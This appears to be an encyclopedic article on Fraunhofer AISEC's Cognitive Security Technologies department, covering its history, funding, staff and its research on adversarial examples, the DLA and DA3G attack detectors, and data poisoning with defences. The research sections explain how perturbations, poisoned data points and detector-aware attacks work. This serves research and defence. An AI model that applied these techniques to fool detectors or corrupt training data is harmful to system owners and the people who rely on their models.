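# The Cognitive Security Technologies Department at Fraunhofer AISEC: Its Leaders, Aims and Research

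## The department's origin, heads and researchers

Cognitive Security Technologies (CST) is a research department of the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC), a cybersecurity institute in Garching near Munich. Its researchers study how attackers can fool or manipulate AI systems and how to stop them, and they also build AI tools for ordinary IT security work. The department grew out of a research group formed in 2017 and took its present form in 2019. On its web page, *Cognitive Security Technologies*, the department introduces its work on the security of AI systems with the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an AI model gives a wrong answer. An attacker could use such an input to deceive the face recognition in an access control system and get in.

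### The institute and its money

AISEC belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a nonprofit applied research organisation founded in 1949. The organisation is named after Joseph von Fraunhofer (1787–1826), a Munich scholar, inventor and businessman. According to AISEC's website, it has nearly 32,000 employees, 75 institutes and research units, and an annual budget of €3.6 billion, of which Fraunhofer classes €3.1 billion as contract research.

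The term "contract research" is a little misleading, because it also covers publicly funded projects and base funding. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2018/2019*, roughly 70 percent of the contract research money came from industry orders and publicly funded projects. The federal and state governments supplied the other 30 percent as base funding, so that institutes could work on problems that business and society would only face in five or ten years. Companies paid Fraunhofer €867 million in 2024, a bit more than a quarter of the contract research total. AISEC's own mix was similar in 2018, when it earned about €3 million from industry. Industry income had covered more than 30 percent of its operating costs every year since it became an institute. This mix of funding helps explain why the researchers below write conference papers, apply for ministry grants and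 also train companies' staff.

Claudia Eckert set up AISEC's forerunner on 1 December 2008 as a Munich project group of Fraunhofer SIT, a sister institute in Darmstadt. The website gives 2009 as the founding year. From 2009 she also held the chair for IT security at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The group began with hardware and embedded security, which is the protection of chips and of the small computers inside cars, machines and appliances. Neither SIT nor the rest of Fraunhofer covered these subjects then, and industry wanted them. The group became a separate research institution under the name AISEC on 1 July 2011 and, after an evaluation, a full Fraunhofer institute on 1 December 2013. Branch offices opened in Berlin and in Weiden, a town in northern Bavaria. In autumn 2019 the main office moved into a new building on the Garching research campus, next to TUM. The federal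 research ministry and the state of Bavaria shared the building's cost of about €30 million.

Fraunhofer AISEC had 143 people at the end of 2018, 54 of them students. Its *Jahresbericht 2024* lists 166 employees and 66 student assistants, and by 2026 the institute put its staff at around 260. Its research volume grew from €15.66 million in 2022 to €20.77 million in 2024.

### Dating the department

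Fraunhofer AISEC's annual report for 2018/2019 contains four possible dates for the start of the department's work. In the chapter on CST, the institute wrote that researchers in the department had worked where AI and IT security meet since 2009, which would make it one of the first institutes in the world to do so. In the foreword, Eckert and her fellow director Georg Sigl wrote that AISEC had taken up security for and through machine learning in 2014. According to a timeline at the back, cognitive and physical security technologies each got their own research group in 2017, and the cognitive group became a department in 2019 as the number of AI projects rose.

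The 2009 date is hard to believe. The department would not exist for another ten years, and AISEC itself was then a project group a few months old. For those first years, the timeline lists embedded, hardware, automotive and network security, along with digital identities. Industrial security, critical infrastructure and application security came next, and machine learning does not appear. The directors' foreword mentions 2009, but in connection with the institute's cloud computing laboratory. Perhaps some later members of the department were already interested in learning algorithms, or perhaps the date was counted from the founding of the institute.

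Konstantin Böttinger headed the department in 2019, and his page at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) lists his papers from 2012 onward. The first describes a secure design for smart electricity meters, and one from 2015 deals with encrypted internet traffic. Most of those from 2016 and 2017 are about fuzzing, which means finding software bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. No title mentions a learning method until 2018, when he published "Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing" and, with Peter Schneider, a paper on anomaly detection in networks of computer-controlled machinery. Anomaly detection means learning what normal data looks like and flagging whatever departs from it.

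This is one man's list, and his colleagues may well have started earlier, so it does not disprove the 2014 date. It does not support the 2009 date, however. The safest reading is that AISEC took up the theme around 2014, formed a group for it in 2017 and made it a department in 2019.

CST became a department quickly by the institute's standards. The 2019 organisation chart lists it as one of six research departments, while Physical Security Technologies, which started in the same year as CST, is still one of two "innovation groups". The word "cognitive" was also in fashion at Fraunhofer. In spring 2018, thirteen of its institutes formed a cluster for "cognitive internet technologies", with AISEC as its spokesperson. There, too, the word meant little more than "enriched with AI".

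### The Bavarian grant

At some point after the promotion, the Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs gave AISEC €5 million for a project in the department's field, called "Cognitive Security", as part of the state's high-tech agenda. The minister, Hubert Aiwanger, handed over the funding notice. The announcement, Invest in Bavaria's *Funding for Fraunhofer Institute*, is undated, but it describes CST as a department and Eckert as head of the institute, so it must date from between 2019 and autumn 2026, when the institute's leadership changed.

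The plan was to develop example applications in three scenarios:

- establishing situation information, that is, an up-to-date picture of what is happening
- security in mobility, a field in which Aiwanger singled out autonomous driving
- AI for security checks

Eckert added that the institute was developing ways to test and certify AI systems, and tools to help companies find and fix weak points in their AI. These were intentions, and the announcement contains no results. The grant of five million euros equals nearly a third of the institute's entire research budget for 2022, although a project of this kind would normally spread the money over several years.

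### From Böttinger to Sperl and Wunder

The 2019 chart shows Böttinger as the department's only head. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Annual Report 2022* lists him and Philip Sperl as joint heads. In the report for 2024, published in May 2025, Sperl and Gerhard Wunder each have the title of head of department (*Abteilungsleiter*), and Böttinger is named only as a co-author of papers. Sperl (2025) also signed *AI and Security*, a set of slides dated 2 April, as head of department.

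So Böttinger gave up the post at some point between the 2022 report and spring 2025. As of May 2025, Sperl and Wunder headed the department with equal titles. The 2024 report contains no explanation of the change or of how the two divide their duties, and lists them side by side as contacts at the end of a chapter on generative AI. Since two people already shared the post in 2022, Wunder seems to have taken over Böttinger's half, but Sperl may have led alone for a time.

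They appear in a chapter about AIgenCY, a project on the opportunities and risks of generative AI for cybersecurity. AISEC leads the project, and the federal research ministry funds it with €5 million over three years. The partners are CISPA (a national research centre for information security), two Berlin universities and the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha.

Böttinger holds a doctorate in the natural sciences (Dr. rer. nat.). TUM lists him as an external doctoral candidate, someone who writes a thesis at the university while working elsewhere, in his case at AISEC, but that entry is out of date, since the 2019 chart already gives him the doctoral title. He worked on software bugs before moving into AI security. His fuzzing papers of 2016 and 2017 used search strategies modelled on nature, including how animals forage and how bacteria follow chemical traces. In the same period he worked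 on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers share code. A 2017 paper examined how copying and pasting code from the site affects the security of Android apps, and its 2019 sequel used deep learning to nudge programmers toward stronger cryptography. From 2021 on, most of his papers concern attacks on AI models, ways to detect them, and anomaly detection.

After he stopped leading the department, he still appeared as a co-author with its researchers on five papers in the 2024 list. Papers often appear a year or more after the work is done, so these are weak evidence of where he was working in 2024.

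Sperl, an electrical engineer and computer scientist from Munich, has spent his whole career so far at AISEC. He arrived in 2015 to write his bachelor's thesis on fault attacks, in which an attacker causes errors in a chip to learn its secrets. During his master's degree at TUM, he stayed on as a research assistant in the Hardware Security department. He worked there on side-channel analysis, which extracts secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. After a master's thesis that combined hardware security with machine learning, he joined CST as a research scientist and became co-head four years later.

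The move from chips to neural networks involved a similar kind of analysis. Side-channel analysts infer what a device is doing internally from signals it leaks unintentionally. Sperl's doctoral project, "Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis", likewise examined internal activity, in this case that of a network's artificial neurons, to protect the network against attack. Fraunhofer AISEC named object recognition in self-driving cars as one use. As co-head, Sperl continued to supervise students' theses and publish on anomaly detection and adversarial attacks, with a team of mathematicians, physicists, computer scientists and electrical engineers.

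Wunder came to the post as a professor with a doctorate in engineering and a habilitation, the German qualification for a university chair. The 2024 report has a contact entry for him but no portrait.

### The researchers

Nicolas Müller is the department's specialist for audio deepfakes, which are speech that AI has generated or altered to sound like a real person. His 2019 papers dealt with attacks on wireless sensor networks, wrongly labelled training data, and a collection of privacy policies for checking compliance with European data protection law. In 2022 he published three papers on audio deepfakes, covering whether detectors cope with new material, whether a fake can be traced to its maker, and how well people recognise fakes by ear. In the 2024 list he is first author of four papers, three of them about synthetic or manipulated voices. The subject had meanwhile become central to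 the department's work. In a November 2023 presentation, *IT-Sicherheit und künstliche Intelligenz*, Müller (2023) gave deepfakes and the detection of manipulation as one of CST's three themes.

Müller also does much of the teaching. His teaching web page lists a TUM lecture course on machine learning and IT security, which he gave three times between 2021 and the winter of 2022/23, and seminars on adversarial machine learning. It also lists more recent guest lectureships at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg (winter 2025/26) and at the technical university of applied sciences in Ingolstadt (summer 2026). He has taught courses for industry at the Fraunhofer Academy, the organisation's training arm, since 2018, with no end date listed. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's 2024 report, one purpose of such training is to teach banks and payment companies to secure the models that flag suspicious transactions,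 so that fraudsters cannot evade them.

Pascal Debus heads the department's Quantum Security Technologies group and has led the quantum work since 2022. He has bachelor's and master's degrees in physics from ETH Zürich and further degrees in mathematics and business administration, and he has worked as a software developer. In 2019 he wrote with Müller and Böttinger about detecting attacks in sensor networks. He specializes in quantum machine learning, which runs learning algorithms on quantum computers. These computers calculate with qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1.

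Debus's group is studying with the software company SAP whether quantum algorithms can spot unusual events, such as suspicious access attempts, in cloud service logs. It is also examining how attackers might manipulate quantum learning systems, in a project with the consultancy d-fine for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Much of this work is preparation, because quantum computers are still weak (the most powerful one in 2022 had 433 qubits). Debus argues that engineers should build security into the machines while they are still designing them.

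The publication lists show what the other researchers worked on, but little else about them. Karla Pizzi's 2022 papers concern adversarial examples, including ones hidden in audio, which a listener may not notice but which mislead a speech recognition system. Ching-Yu Kao worked with her on repairing manipulated inputs and detecting doctored images, and their paper on images won a prize for best paper in its conference session. Jan-Philipp Schulze was first author of three papers on anomaly detection in 2022, all with Sperl and Böttinger. Huang Xiao, an early member, worked on data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data so that the model behaves wrongly.

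Kao is also in the 2024 list, as first author of a paper on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse image recognition. Pizzi, Schulze and Xiao are not in that list, though this does not mean that they had left. Sperl, Müller and Debus were all visibly active in the department's research in 2024, and the institute presented each of them in a current role that year.

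Franziska Boenisch, who comes from outside the department and studies privacy in machine learning, became a director of the institute on 1 October 2026, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases*. She took up a chair at TUM at the same time. Sigl became managing director, the position Eckert had held. Eckert is president of the German Academy of Science and Engineering, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Annual Report 2025*.

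Boenisch had worked at AISEC before, in a department other than CST. The institute's 2022 list includes two of her papers. One, written with Christopher Mühl, is about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single person in its data. In the paper, the limit can differ from person to person, so people who want more protection can have it. Her subject is close to CST's own, since Müller teaches companies to prevent security problems such as models leaking their training data.

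## The department's mission and what it means by "cognitive security"

CST works in two areas, which Fraunhofer AISEC describes on the department's web page as "applying AI methods in IT security" and "security of machine learning and AI algorithms". In the first, the researchers build partly automated software that helps people examine and protect sensitive systems. In the second, they work on protecting AI itself, and the department also offers tests to companies that want to harden their models.

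The institute cites complexity as its reason for the first direction. Ever smaller devices are going online, critical infrastructure now depends on insecure networks, and people have digital identities to protect, so security work needs more automation.

On this page the words "cognitive security" occur only inside the department's name, without a definition. In practice they stand for both directions together.

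### What the department offers

The department divides its services into evaluating, designing and maintaining security. To evaluate security, its staff test AI-based products such as face recognition cameras and systems that identify users by voice. They check datasets for accidental errors, such as wrong labels, and for deliberate poisoning. They also use AI in attacks on hardware, such as side-channel attacks on embedded devices.

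The design services include ways to train a model on someone else's data while keeping the data or the model confidential. The department also helps customers evaluate security logs with software that processes human language. Its maintenance services include prototypes for anomaly and fraud detection, algorithms that detect deepfakes, and automated tools for complying with European data protection law.

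Fraunhofer AISEC's *Unsere Mission*, an overview with figures for 2024, gives these three headings as the mission of the whole institute, which has seven research departments. They fit CST loosely. For instance, training courses count as maintenance, and log analysis counts as design, although a company would analyze logs every day on a running system.

In his 2023 presentation, Müller described the department's work under three themes. AI-based security included searching compiled programs for known patterns, checking compliance, and watching network traffic for intruders. The security of AI included penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weak points) and measurements of robustness that could support a certificate. He also listed a privacy service called machine unlearning, which removes personal data from a trained model without making it perform worse. For deepfakes, the department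 offered detection and awareness-raising.

The institute also describes itself as a national leader in hardening AI and analysing its robustness. It points to its publications and industrial partners, but does not compare itself with other German groups.

### How the idea changed

Fraunhofer AISEC already described both directions in its 2018/2019 annual report. It wrote that AI models had to become secure, and that "cognitive methods" were a paradigm shift for IT security because AI could combine very different data sources and warn of attacks early. But the passage headed "Cognitive Security: the future of IT security" (in German) covers only AI as a tool. The security of AI itself comes up in a separate passage about factories, so the term "cognitive security" covered less at that point than the department did.

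The passage names three technologies. The first, predictive security, means forecasting attacks. The second, human-machine interface security, concerns the points where people and machines interact, and the department's web page pairs it with authentication, which means checking a user's identity. The report does not explain the third, AI forensics, which probably means using AI to reconstruct an incident but could also mean examining an AI system after it has failed. The passage also gives a more concrete example, a project to put machine learning on very small sensors so that they can detect anomalies themselves and send a warning.

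By 2024 the institute had a shorter description of the department, "security for, with and through AI", which added "with" to the directors' earlier "for and through". The institute does not explain how "with" differs from "through", but "with" may refer to people using AI tools and "through" to AI doing the protecting.

Sperl set out a wider picture in his talk of 2 April 2025, whose full title was "AI and Security – Hinder or Foster Each Other?". Sperl divided the risks into three:

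- tricking AI, by changing a system's output or extracting information from it
- AI as an attack tool, for automated attacks on a large scale
- tricking humans, with deepfakes made by generative AI

He put three uses of AI for security on the other side: detecting intrusions and threats, analysing software, and checking compliance. He concluded that AI and IT security are "no longer clearly separated" and that research is creating more and more links between them. He also said regulation was needed, "but with caution", though he did not specify in the slides what that caution would involve.

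The 2025 talk differs from the 2018/2019 report mainly in who attacks and who is harmed. The report treated AI as something to protect or a tool for defense. In the talk, attackers also use AI, and one of the three risks is the deception of people. The department's growing work on deepfakes accounts for much of this change.

The label also appears in Müller's teaching. His teaching page lists an industry course called "Cognitive Cyber Security", which has run since 2018 under Fraunhofer's Big Data and AI Alliance. A second industry course, running since 2019, has the plainer name "Machine Learning for IT-Security", similar to that of his TUM lectures. Debus and Müller also teach a machine learning course to managers and security experts. Fraunhofer's description of it also puts AI as a tool first, with anomaly detection as the main example and attacks on AI left to a closing outlook.

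### The case for AI-based security

The 2018/2019 report contains an argument for cognitive security, though not set out in steps. It can be put like this:

1. Cyberattacks are growing in number and in quality.
2. Companies and factories produce more and more data, and security experts need help to monitor it.
3. There are too few security specialists.
4. Systems that use machine learning can keep improving from the data they collect.
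5. So the future of IT security lies in AI-based security.

The institute gave no figures for the first three premises in this passage. IBM's *Seguridad cognitiva* (2016), the Spanish edition of a white paper, had made nearly the same argument three years earlier and gave the number of unfilled information security jobs as 208,000. In a post announcing a security product the next month, IBM counted more than a million security bulletins, threat reports and news articles a year, far more than any analyst could read. The premises are not very controversial, although IBM had a commercial interest in promoting them.

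The argument for *learning* systems depends on the fourth premise, that attacks change too fast for fixed rules. Without it, having too much data for people to read only justifies some form of automation, such as an ordinary virus scanner with a fixed list of known viruses. IBM stated this premise openly, while AISEC implied it in its remarks about systems that develop continuously.

It is less clear that AI makes up for the shortage of specialists. AISEC's example is a filter that raises an alarm when it spots anomalies in a network. According to IBM's white paper, a strategy built on catching malware, outliers and anomalies tends to produce too many false alarms, and someone has to check them. Experts could therefore still be short of time, even if the filter saves them a great deal of reading.

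If all four premises hold, they support the claim that monitoring will rely heavily on AI, with people still involved. "The future of IT security" is too strong a conclusion, because most of AISEC's other departments work on things like chips, operating systems and cryptography, where protection doesn't depend on a learning system noticing an attack. The narrower claim is also closer to the department's description of its products as semi-automated.

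### A defence that is also a target

One objection to AI defences is that they give attackers another target. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who heads the System Security Lab at TU Darmstadt, says in The Decoder's *Does AI need a new cybersecurity mindset?* that AI systems depend so much on data that attackers can easily manipulate them, often covertly. AISEC acknowledged in the chapter that promoted cognitive security that AI-based systems are highly susceptible to manipulation and disruption.

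The objection is strongest against the fourth premise. A detector that keeps learning from the traffic it monitors also learns from an attacker's traffic. An attacker who introduces suspicious behaviour slowly enough may get the detector to treat it as normal, exploiting the ability to learn that was supposed to give the defender an advantage over fixed rules.

The department's second line of work is therefore to make the AI itself secure. In 2018/2019 the institute hoped to do this with explainable and transparent methods, and named certifiable AI systems as the next milestone. The department's web page describes a two-step procedure. The department first tests a model for weaknesses and expresses the result in key figures, so that the owner can judge how vulnerable the system is, much as after a penetration test. It then hardens the model based on the results. *GenAI*, Fraunhofer AISEC's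 newer page on generative AI, gives the same answer in more general terms and warns that untrustworthy systems will turn the opportunities of AI into new risks.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A test may miss weaknesses that the testers didn't think to look for, and the *GenAI* page itself cites success rates of up to 100 percent for targeted attacks on leading AI models. Still, every security product is a possible target, so the objection doesn't justify rejecting AI defences altogether. A particular detector is worth using if it stops more harm than it lets in. The department's key figures would help to judge this, but they measure only the model's weakness. A company would also need to know how many attacks the detector catches that its older tools would miss.

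### Two other meanings

Rand Waltzman, then a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, used "cognitive security" in a quite different sense, for the approach and technologies that would help against mass manipulation. In his 2017 testimony to the U.S. Senate, printed in *Senate Hearing 115-426*, he told senators that traditional cybersecurity defends information infrastructure and does not help against such manipulation.

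To explain the difference, Waltzman compared two attacks. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working, while a "cognitive" one overloads people. In Russia in December 2011, for example, opponents of the government planned to organise a demonstration through a Twitter hashtag. Government supporters flooded the hashtag with ten automatically generated junk tweets per second, and people could no longer find the instructions. Twitter did not intervene because the flood broke none of its rules. Besides technical measures, Waltzman proposed a nonprofit, nongovernmental centre of excellence for research and teaching on information operations, and a study of the legal obstacles.

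Later writers on disinformation used the phrase in Waltzman's sense, but the two examples here both draw on him, so they are not good evidence that the usage had spread independently. Magee (2018) wrote about the state of cognitive security in an interview with Waltzman. The Information Professionals Association's *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, subtitled "The Need for Cognitive Security", has passages that match his testimony almost word for word.

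IBM's meaning is closer to AISEC's. IBM's white paper, as quoted by Security Intelligence, describes cognitive security as technology "able to understand, reason and learn". The main product was Watson for Cyber Security, which IBM announced in May 2016. IBM's experts were annotating thousands of security documents to train it to answer analysts' questions and connect reports with events on a company's network. IBM said Watson would support analysts rather than replace them. Fortune (2016) called "cognitive technologies" IBM's code word for machine learning.

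The second part of IBM's definition is about using automated security technologies to support cognitive systems. The stated purpose is to give these systems context and accuracy. The main difference from CST is that IBM's definition does not mention protecting them from attack.

The passage in AISEC's 2018/2019 report, however, closely resembles IBM's usage. It mentions "cognitive computing", IBM's term for what Watson did. Its heading also resembles the title of an article on cognitive security and Watson, in which the analyst firm KuppingerCole declared that the future of cybersecurity is now. AISEC may have borrowed the vocabulary, or both may have followed the same trend.

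### Four cases

The differences are easier to see in particular attacks.

| Case | CST | Waltzman | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fooled face recognition camera | Yes | No | No |
| A poisoned intrusion detector | Yes | No | The detector, but not its protection |
| A cloned voice in a fraud call | Yes | Borderline | Only if AI helps analysts spot the fraud |
| A disinformation campaign | Only in part | Yes | No |

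The camera is a standard case for CST, because the attacker deceives a machine. No human belief needs to change, so Waltzman's sense of the term does not apply. The poisoned detector falls under both of CST's directions, since it is a security tool that uses AI and also an AI system under attack. IBM's definition covers the detector as a product but not the protection of its training data.

CST's and Waltzman's concerns are most alike in the case of the cloned voice. The caller uses AI to deceive a person, which is Sperl's third risk, and a deepfake detector might help. Waltzman was also concerned with deception, but on the scale of crowds and countries rather than a call to one employee.

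Disinformation is another area where the department's work differs from Waltzman's idea of cognitive security. Waltzman described a case from India in September 2013, when someone posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that identified the victims as Hindu and the mob as Muslim. The killing was real, but it had not happened in India. Rumours spread, and it took 13,000 troops to end the violence that followed. Even a perfect deepfake detector would have classified the video as genuine. AISEC counts disinformation among the threats from generative AI, and CST can help when a campaign uses faked recordings, but a false caption on a real video needs a different kind of defence.

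### A field or a department?

This combination of subjects is a field that other people in Germany also work on, under other names. *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, covers information security "of and through AI". One half deals with attacks on AI and protection against them, and the other with using AI for tasks such as threat detection and access management. Norbert Pohlmann (2024), a professor of cybersecurity in Gelsenkirchen, divided a lecture on AI and IT security into AI for IT security, attackers who use AI, and IT security for AI. His division is close to Sperl's scheme of the following year.

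The people around CST also often don't use the phrase "cognitive security". TUM's *Exploring the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity*, a report on a talk Böttinger gave at SAP, mentions both of the department's directions without using it. The Fraunhofer Big Data and AI Alliance hosts the "Cognitive Cyber Security" course, but its *IT security for Artificial Intelligence* has a plainly descriptive title. Fraunhofer's *Secure AI Systems* takes its title from an AISEC project with Debus and Wunder as contacts. Fraunhofer AISEC's 2026 home page, *Innovating with security*, introduces CST under the heading "Artificial intelligence and IT security".

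The clearest outside adopter of the term is the Bavarian economics ministry, which used "Cognitive Security" for the project it funded at AISEC. This is weak evidence of wider usage, since the ministry was repeating the name of a project it funded. In the department's sense, "cognitive security" seems to be the name of a department and some of its projects and courses, while the field usually goes by a plainer description such as "AI and IT security".

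## Research on attacks against AI systems and defences

Adversarial examples work because a model adds up many small effects. A simple model might take 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness values of 1,000 pixels, multiply each by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and add up the results to get a score. An attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.001, but together they raise it by 1. If the model outputs "yes" for any score above zero, every image that scored between −1 and 0 now gets a "yes". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03.

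Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond similarly to tiny changes. An attacker with access to the network can calculate its gradient, which gives the most harmful direction for each input. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works.

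Sperl, Kao and colleagues wrote in *DLA* (2019) that nobody had yet found a general defence. Sperl still called a general protection scheme "missing" in his doctoral thesis, *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023). The department's best-known defences are two detectors that try to spot attacks from activity inside the network.

### Dense-Layer-Analysis

The first detector, Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA), appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at a conference in 2020. It works in four steps:

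1. The defender attacks their own network with known methods and keeps the adversarial examples that succeed.
2. The defender feeds these examples and the untouched originals to the network, and records the activations (the neurons' output values) in its dense layers, where every neuron connects to all neurons of the layer before.
3. A second network, the alarm model, learns from these recordings to tell attacks from normal inputs.
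4. In operation the two networks run side by side, and an alarm brings in a human expert.

The protected network itself stays as it was, so it loses no accuracy.

Sperl and colleagues tested the method mainly on two standard image collections, MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs), using five attacks, including FGSM, PGD and C&W. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Alarm models tested on the attack they were trained on scored between 0.975 and 0.993 on MNIST, but only between 0.727 and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. Roughly half the images were attacks, so a detector that flagged every image would score about 0.67. In smaller trials, the method scored 0.960 on film reviews and 0.820 on recorded speech.

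False alarms are a practical problem. On CIFAR-10, the alarm models flagged 22 percent of normal images and missed 16 percent of attacks. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the human expert would have to look at about 220 harmless images to have an 84 percent chance of seeing the attack. False alarms are the more common error in the preprint, while missed attacks are more common in the thesis. In the thesis, Sperl also warned about false alarms and recommended adapting the method to each use before deploying it in sensitive settings.

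The preprint's claim that DLA would "most likely" detect future attacks is also too optimistic. When the researchers tested alarm models on attacks other than the ones they were trained on, most results on MNIST were still good. But the average score for C&W examples on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.50, lower than if the models had flagged every input.

The hardest test for the detector is an attacker who knows about it and tries to fool both networks at once. In the team's trial, such an attacker succeeded 99 percent of the time on MNIST, with changes about 62 percent larger than before. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was 84.1 percent, and the average change, measured as the straight-line distance between the two images' pixel values, grew from 0.14 to 5.06. Sperl argued in the thesis that people could see changes of this size, so the attacks should not count as successes. But in *Evading Adversarial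 Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues cut the accuracy of a DLA-protected classifier to 0 percent, and the detector did worse than random guessing. DLA is therefore of historical interest as a defence against informed attackers, though it may still catch careless ones.

### DA3G

The second detector, DA3G, by Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), keeps the alarm model but gives it different information. The defender treats the network's answer as correct and calculates how training would adjust the network's parameters to fit it better. This is again a gradient, but with respect to the parameters instead of the input. An adversarial image still looks like its original class, but the network assigns it to another, and this mismatch leaves a pattern in the gradient. The alarm model learns the pattern from normal images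 and, in the main tests, 40,000 adversarial ones. To save computing power, the researchers used only the network's last two layers.

They tested DA3G on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) against the PGD, C&W and DeepFool attacks. They measured the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random normal image (0.5 is guessing). According to the thesis, DA3G reached 0.97 or more against known attacks in every case except PGD on MNIST, where it got 0.93 or 0.94. But the results depend heavily on the training examples. When DA3G was trained on 100 adversarial examples covering all three attacks, the AUC was between 0.56 and 0.72.

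According to the abstract, DA3G "reliably detects known as well as unknown attacks". This is true of most combinations in the thesis, but PGD is one large exception. When the alarm model had not been trained on PGD examples, its AUC on them fell to between 0.45 and 0.66, which is close to guessing. Sperl explained that PGD often makes the network very confident in its wrong answer. Training then has almost nothing to correct, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

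Attackers who knew about DA3G could still evade it, but with more difficulty. In the best case for the defence, a PGD attack on one MNIST network levelled off at a success rate of 66.8 percent. On one of the two CIFAR-10 networks, it reached 100 percent. C&W attackers had to make changes nearly twice as large as on an unprotected network. DA3G's designers ran these tests themselves, and DLA had also looked fairly strong in its own designers' tests before outsiders broke it, so it is safest to conclude only that DA3G makes attacks harder.

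### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose a model fits a straight line to the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The line has a slope of 1. An attacker adds one point, (4,0), and the slope drops to 0.2. The model now predicts 1.4 at position 3, where the true value is 3. One point has such a large effect because the usual fitting method squares the errors, which gives large errors extra influence, and because a point at the far end of the data affects the slope more than one near the middle.

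Huang Xiao worked on attacks against AI systems before the department existed. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied feature selection, the step in which a learning method decides which properties of the data to use. Their test case was detecting malicious PDF files by how often each of 114 keywords occurs in a file. They drew five training sets of 300 files each, tested on 5,000 files at a time, and added up to 75 poisoned files to each set, or a fifth of the resulting training data.

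At that level, the error of LASSO, a method that relies on only a few features, rose from 2 to 20 percent. Less than 5 percent poisoned data was enough to make its choice of features almost random. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar files instead of the real training data. Ridge regression, which spreads its weight over many features, was somewhat more robust. The researchers tested no defence, but their result suggests avoiding models that depend on a few features, because these are easier to manipulate.

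Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied poisoning in linear regression, where a model predicts a number, and proposed a defence called Trim. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, extended this work to nonlinear models, testing seven kinds of model on 26 datasets. Their attacker knows nothing about the model and has only some data similar to the training data. The attack, called Flip, takes genuine data points with very high or very low target values and moves each value to the opposite end of the plausible range. Adding 4 percent poisoned data doubled the squared error of most models.

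Müller and his co-authors used warfarin as their main case. Too high a dose of this blood thinner causes bleeding, and too low a dose causes clots. The dataset came from 59 contributors, who supplied an average of about 1.7 percent each. When the researchers added 2 percent poisoned data, roughly one contributor's share, the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20 percent of the right one) fell by 21 percent for the median model.

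To clean such data, Trim fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, and repeats. In the straight-line example, the poisoned line has the same error at the genuine point (3,3) as at the planted point (4,0), so the errors from one fit don't show which to remove. Trim also has to be told how much of the data is poisoned, which a defender usually doesn't know. The team's improved version, iTrim, tries a range of amounts and stops where removing more points no longer sharply reduces the training error. The table gives the average dosing error in the warfarin case.

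| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | Poison, then iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

iTrim undid nearly all the damage, in about 1.6 minutes per dataset. However, Huber regression barely needed it. This method was designed to limit the influence of outliers, and it also had the lowest error of all seven models on clean data. For warfarin, then, choosing a robust model would have worked about as well as the new defence.

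Flip produces extreme values, which a search for large errors should find. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes subtler poison and is a reason not to treat the 2020 result as a general solution.

### What a vulnerability figure can guarantee

The department tests companies' models and then hardens them. Its web page does not list the metrics it uses to measure a model's vulnerability, but the thesis contains two obvious candidates: the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker may change the input by a fixed amount, and the average change needed for an attack to succeed.

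DLA's history shows that such figures are only as good as the attacks used to produce them. A success rate is therefore the minimum vulnerability of the model, on this kind of data, to an attacker with these means. The rate is still useful for comparing two models, or one model before and after hardening, as long as the attacks are the same and strong enough.

The most common way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the model also learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples. Sperl and colleagues noted that models trained this way can remain vulnerable to other known attacks. The second measurement should therefore include attacks that were not used in the hardening, or the improvement may look larger than it is.

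A guarantee of robustness requires a mathematical bound. In the example with 1,000 inputs, changing each input by up to 0.01 can shift the score by at most 1, so an image with a score above 1 is safe from every attack of that size, including attacks not yet invented. For other models, a Lipschitz bound provides this kind of guarantee by limiting how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) point out in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* that calculating the exact bound for a neural network is computationally intractable in general, although good approximations exist. Even an exact bound covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't protect against poisoned training data or a large sticker on a road sign.

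### Keeping training data private

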